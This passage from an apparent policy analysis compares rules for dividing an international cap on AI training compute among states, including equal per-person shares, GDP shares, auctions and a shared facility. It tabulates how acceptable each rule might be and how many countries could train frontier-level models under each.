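The number of states that could train the most capable models depends on how much compute the training takes. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 8.7 units, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, was using the equivalent of 3.1. The last column of the table shows how many participants would have at least 8.7 units and how many would have at least 3.1, counting the EU as one participant and assuming that no single country in the rest of the world now has 3.1 units.

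| Rule | Would incumbents accept it? | Would latecomers accept it? | Resistance to baseline inflation | Participants at OpenAI's level / SpaceXAI's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present baseline | Most likely of the quota rules | Unlikely without compensation | Low, unless the date is past | 2 / 3 |
| Baseline with a minimum | Likely, at a cost of 6–11% | Some poor states, but not India | Low for large holders | 2 / 4 |
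| US–China parity | Doubtful in Washington | China, but few others | High between the two | 2 / 3 |
| Contraction and convergence, midpoint | Only with a late date or a growing cap | Likely with an early date | Medium | 3 / 4 |
| Shares by GDP | Unlikely in Washington | Europe, but not poor states | High | 3 / 6 |
| Equal shares per person | No, unless quotas are cheap to buy | Yes | High | 2 / about 6 |
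| World auction with equal dividends | Possible at a low price | Poor states, but not China | High | Depends on the bids |
| Shared facility | As an addition to their own compute | Likely | High if shares follow payment | Up to 20 members taking turns |
| Access instead of chips | Likely | For services only | High | Incumbents only |

The judgements about acceptance are estimates. The US government's view of several rules would depend on the price of permits, which nobody will know until there is a cap.

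The number of capable states varies less than the quotas do. With equal shares per person, only China and India would reach OpenAI's level, and the United States would fall short unless it bought more quota. The United States, the EU and Indonesia would also reach SpaceXAI's level under this rule, and Pakistan would be almost exactly at that level. Under GDP shares, Japan and Britain would qualify for the first time. About half of OpenAI's computing serves customers, so a state that wanted only to develop models could manage with less.

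Trade would change these counts, because India could fall below the line by selling quota and the EU could rise above it by buying some. If the treaty also set a uniform threshold for training runs, the choice of rule would mainly affect how many copies of the permitted models each country could run.
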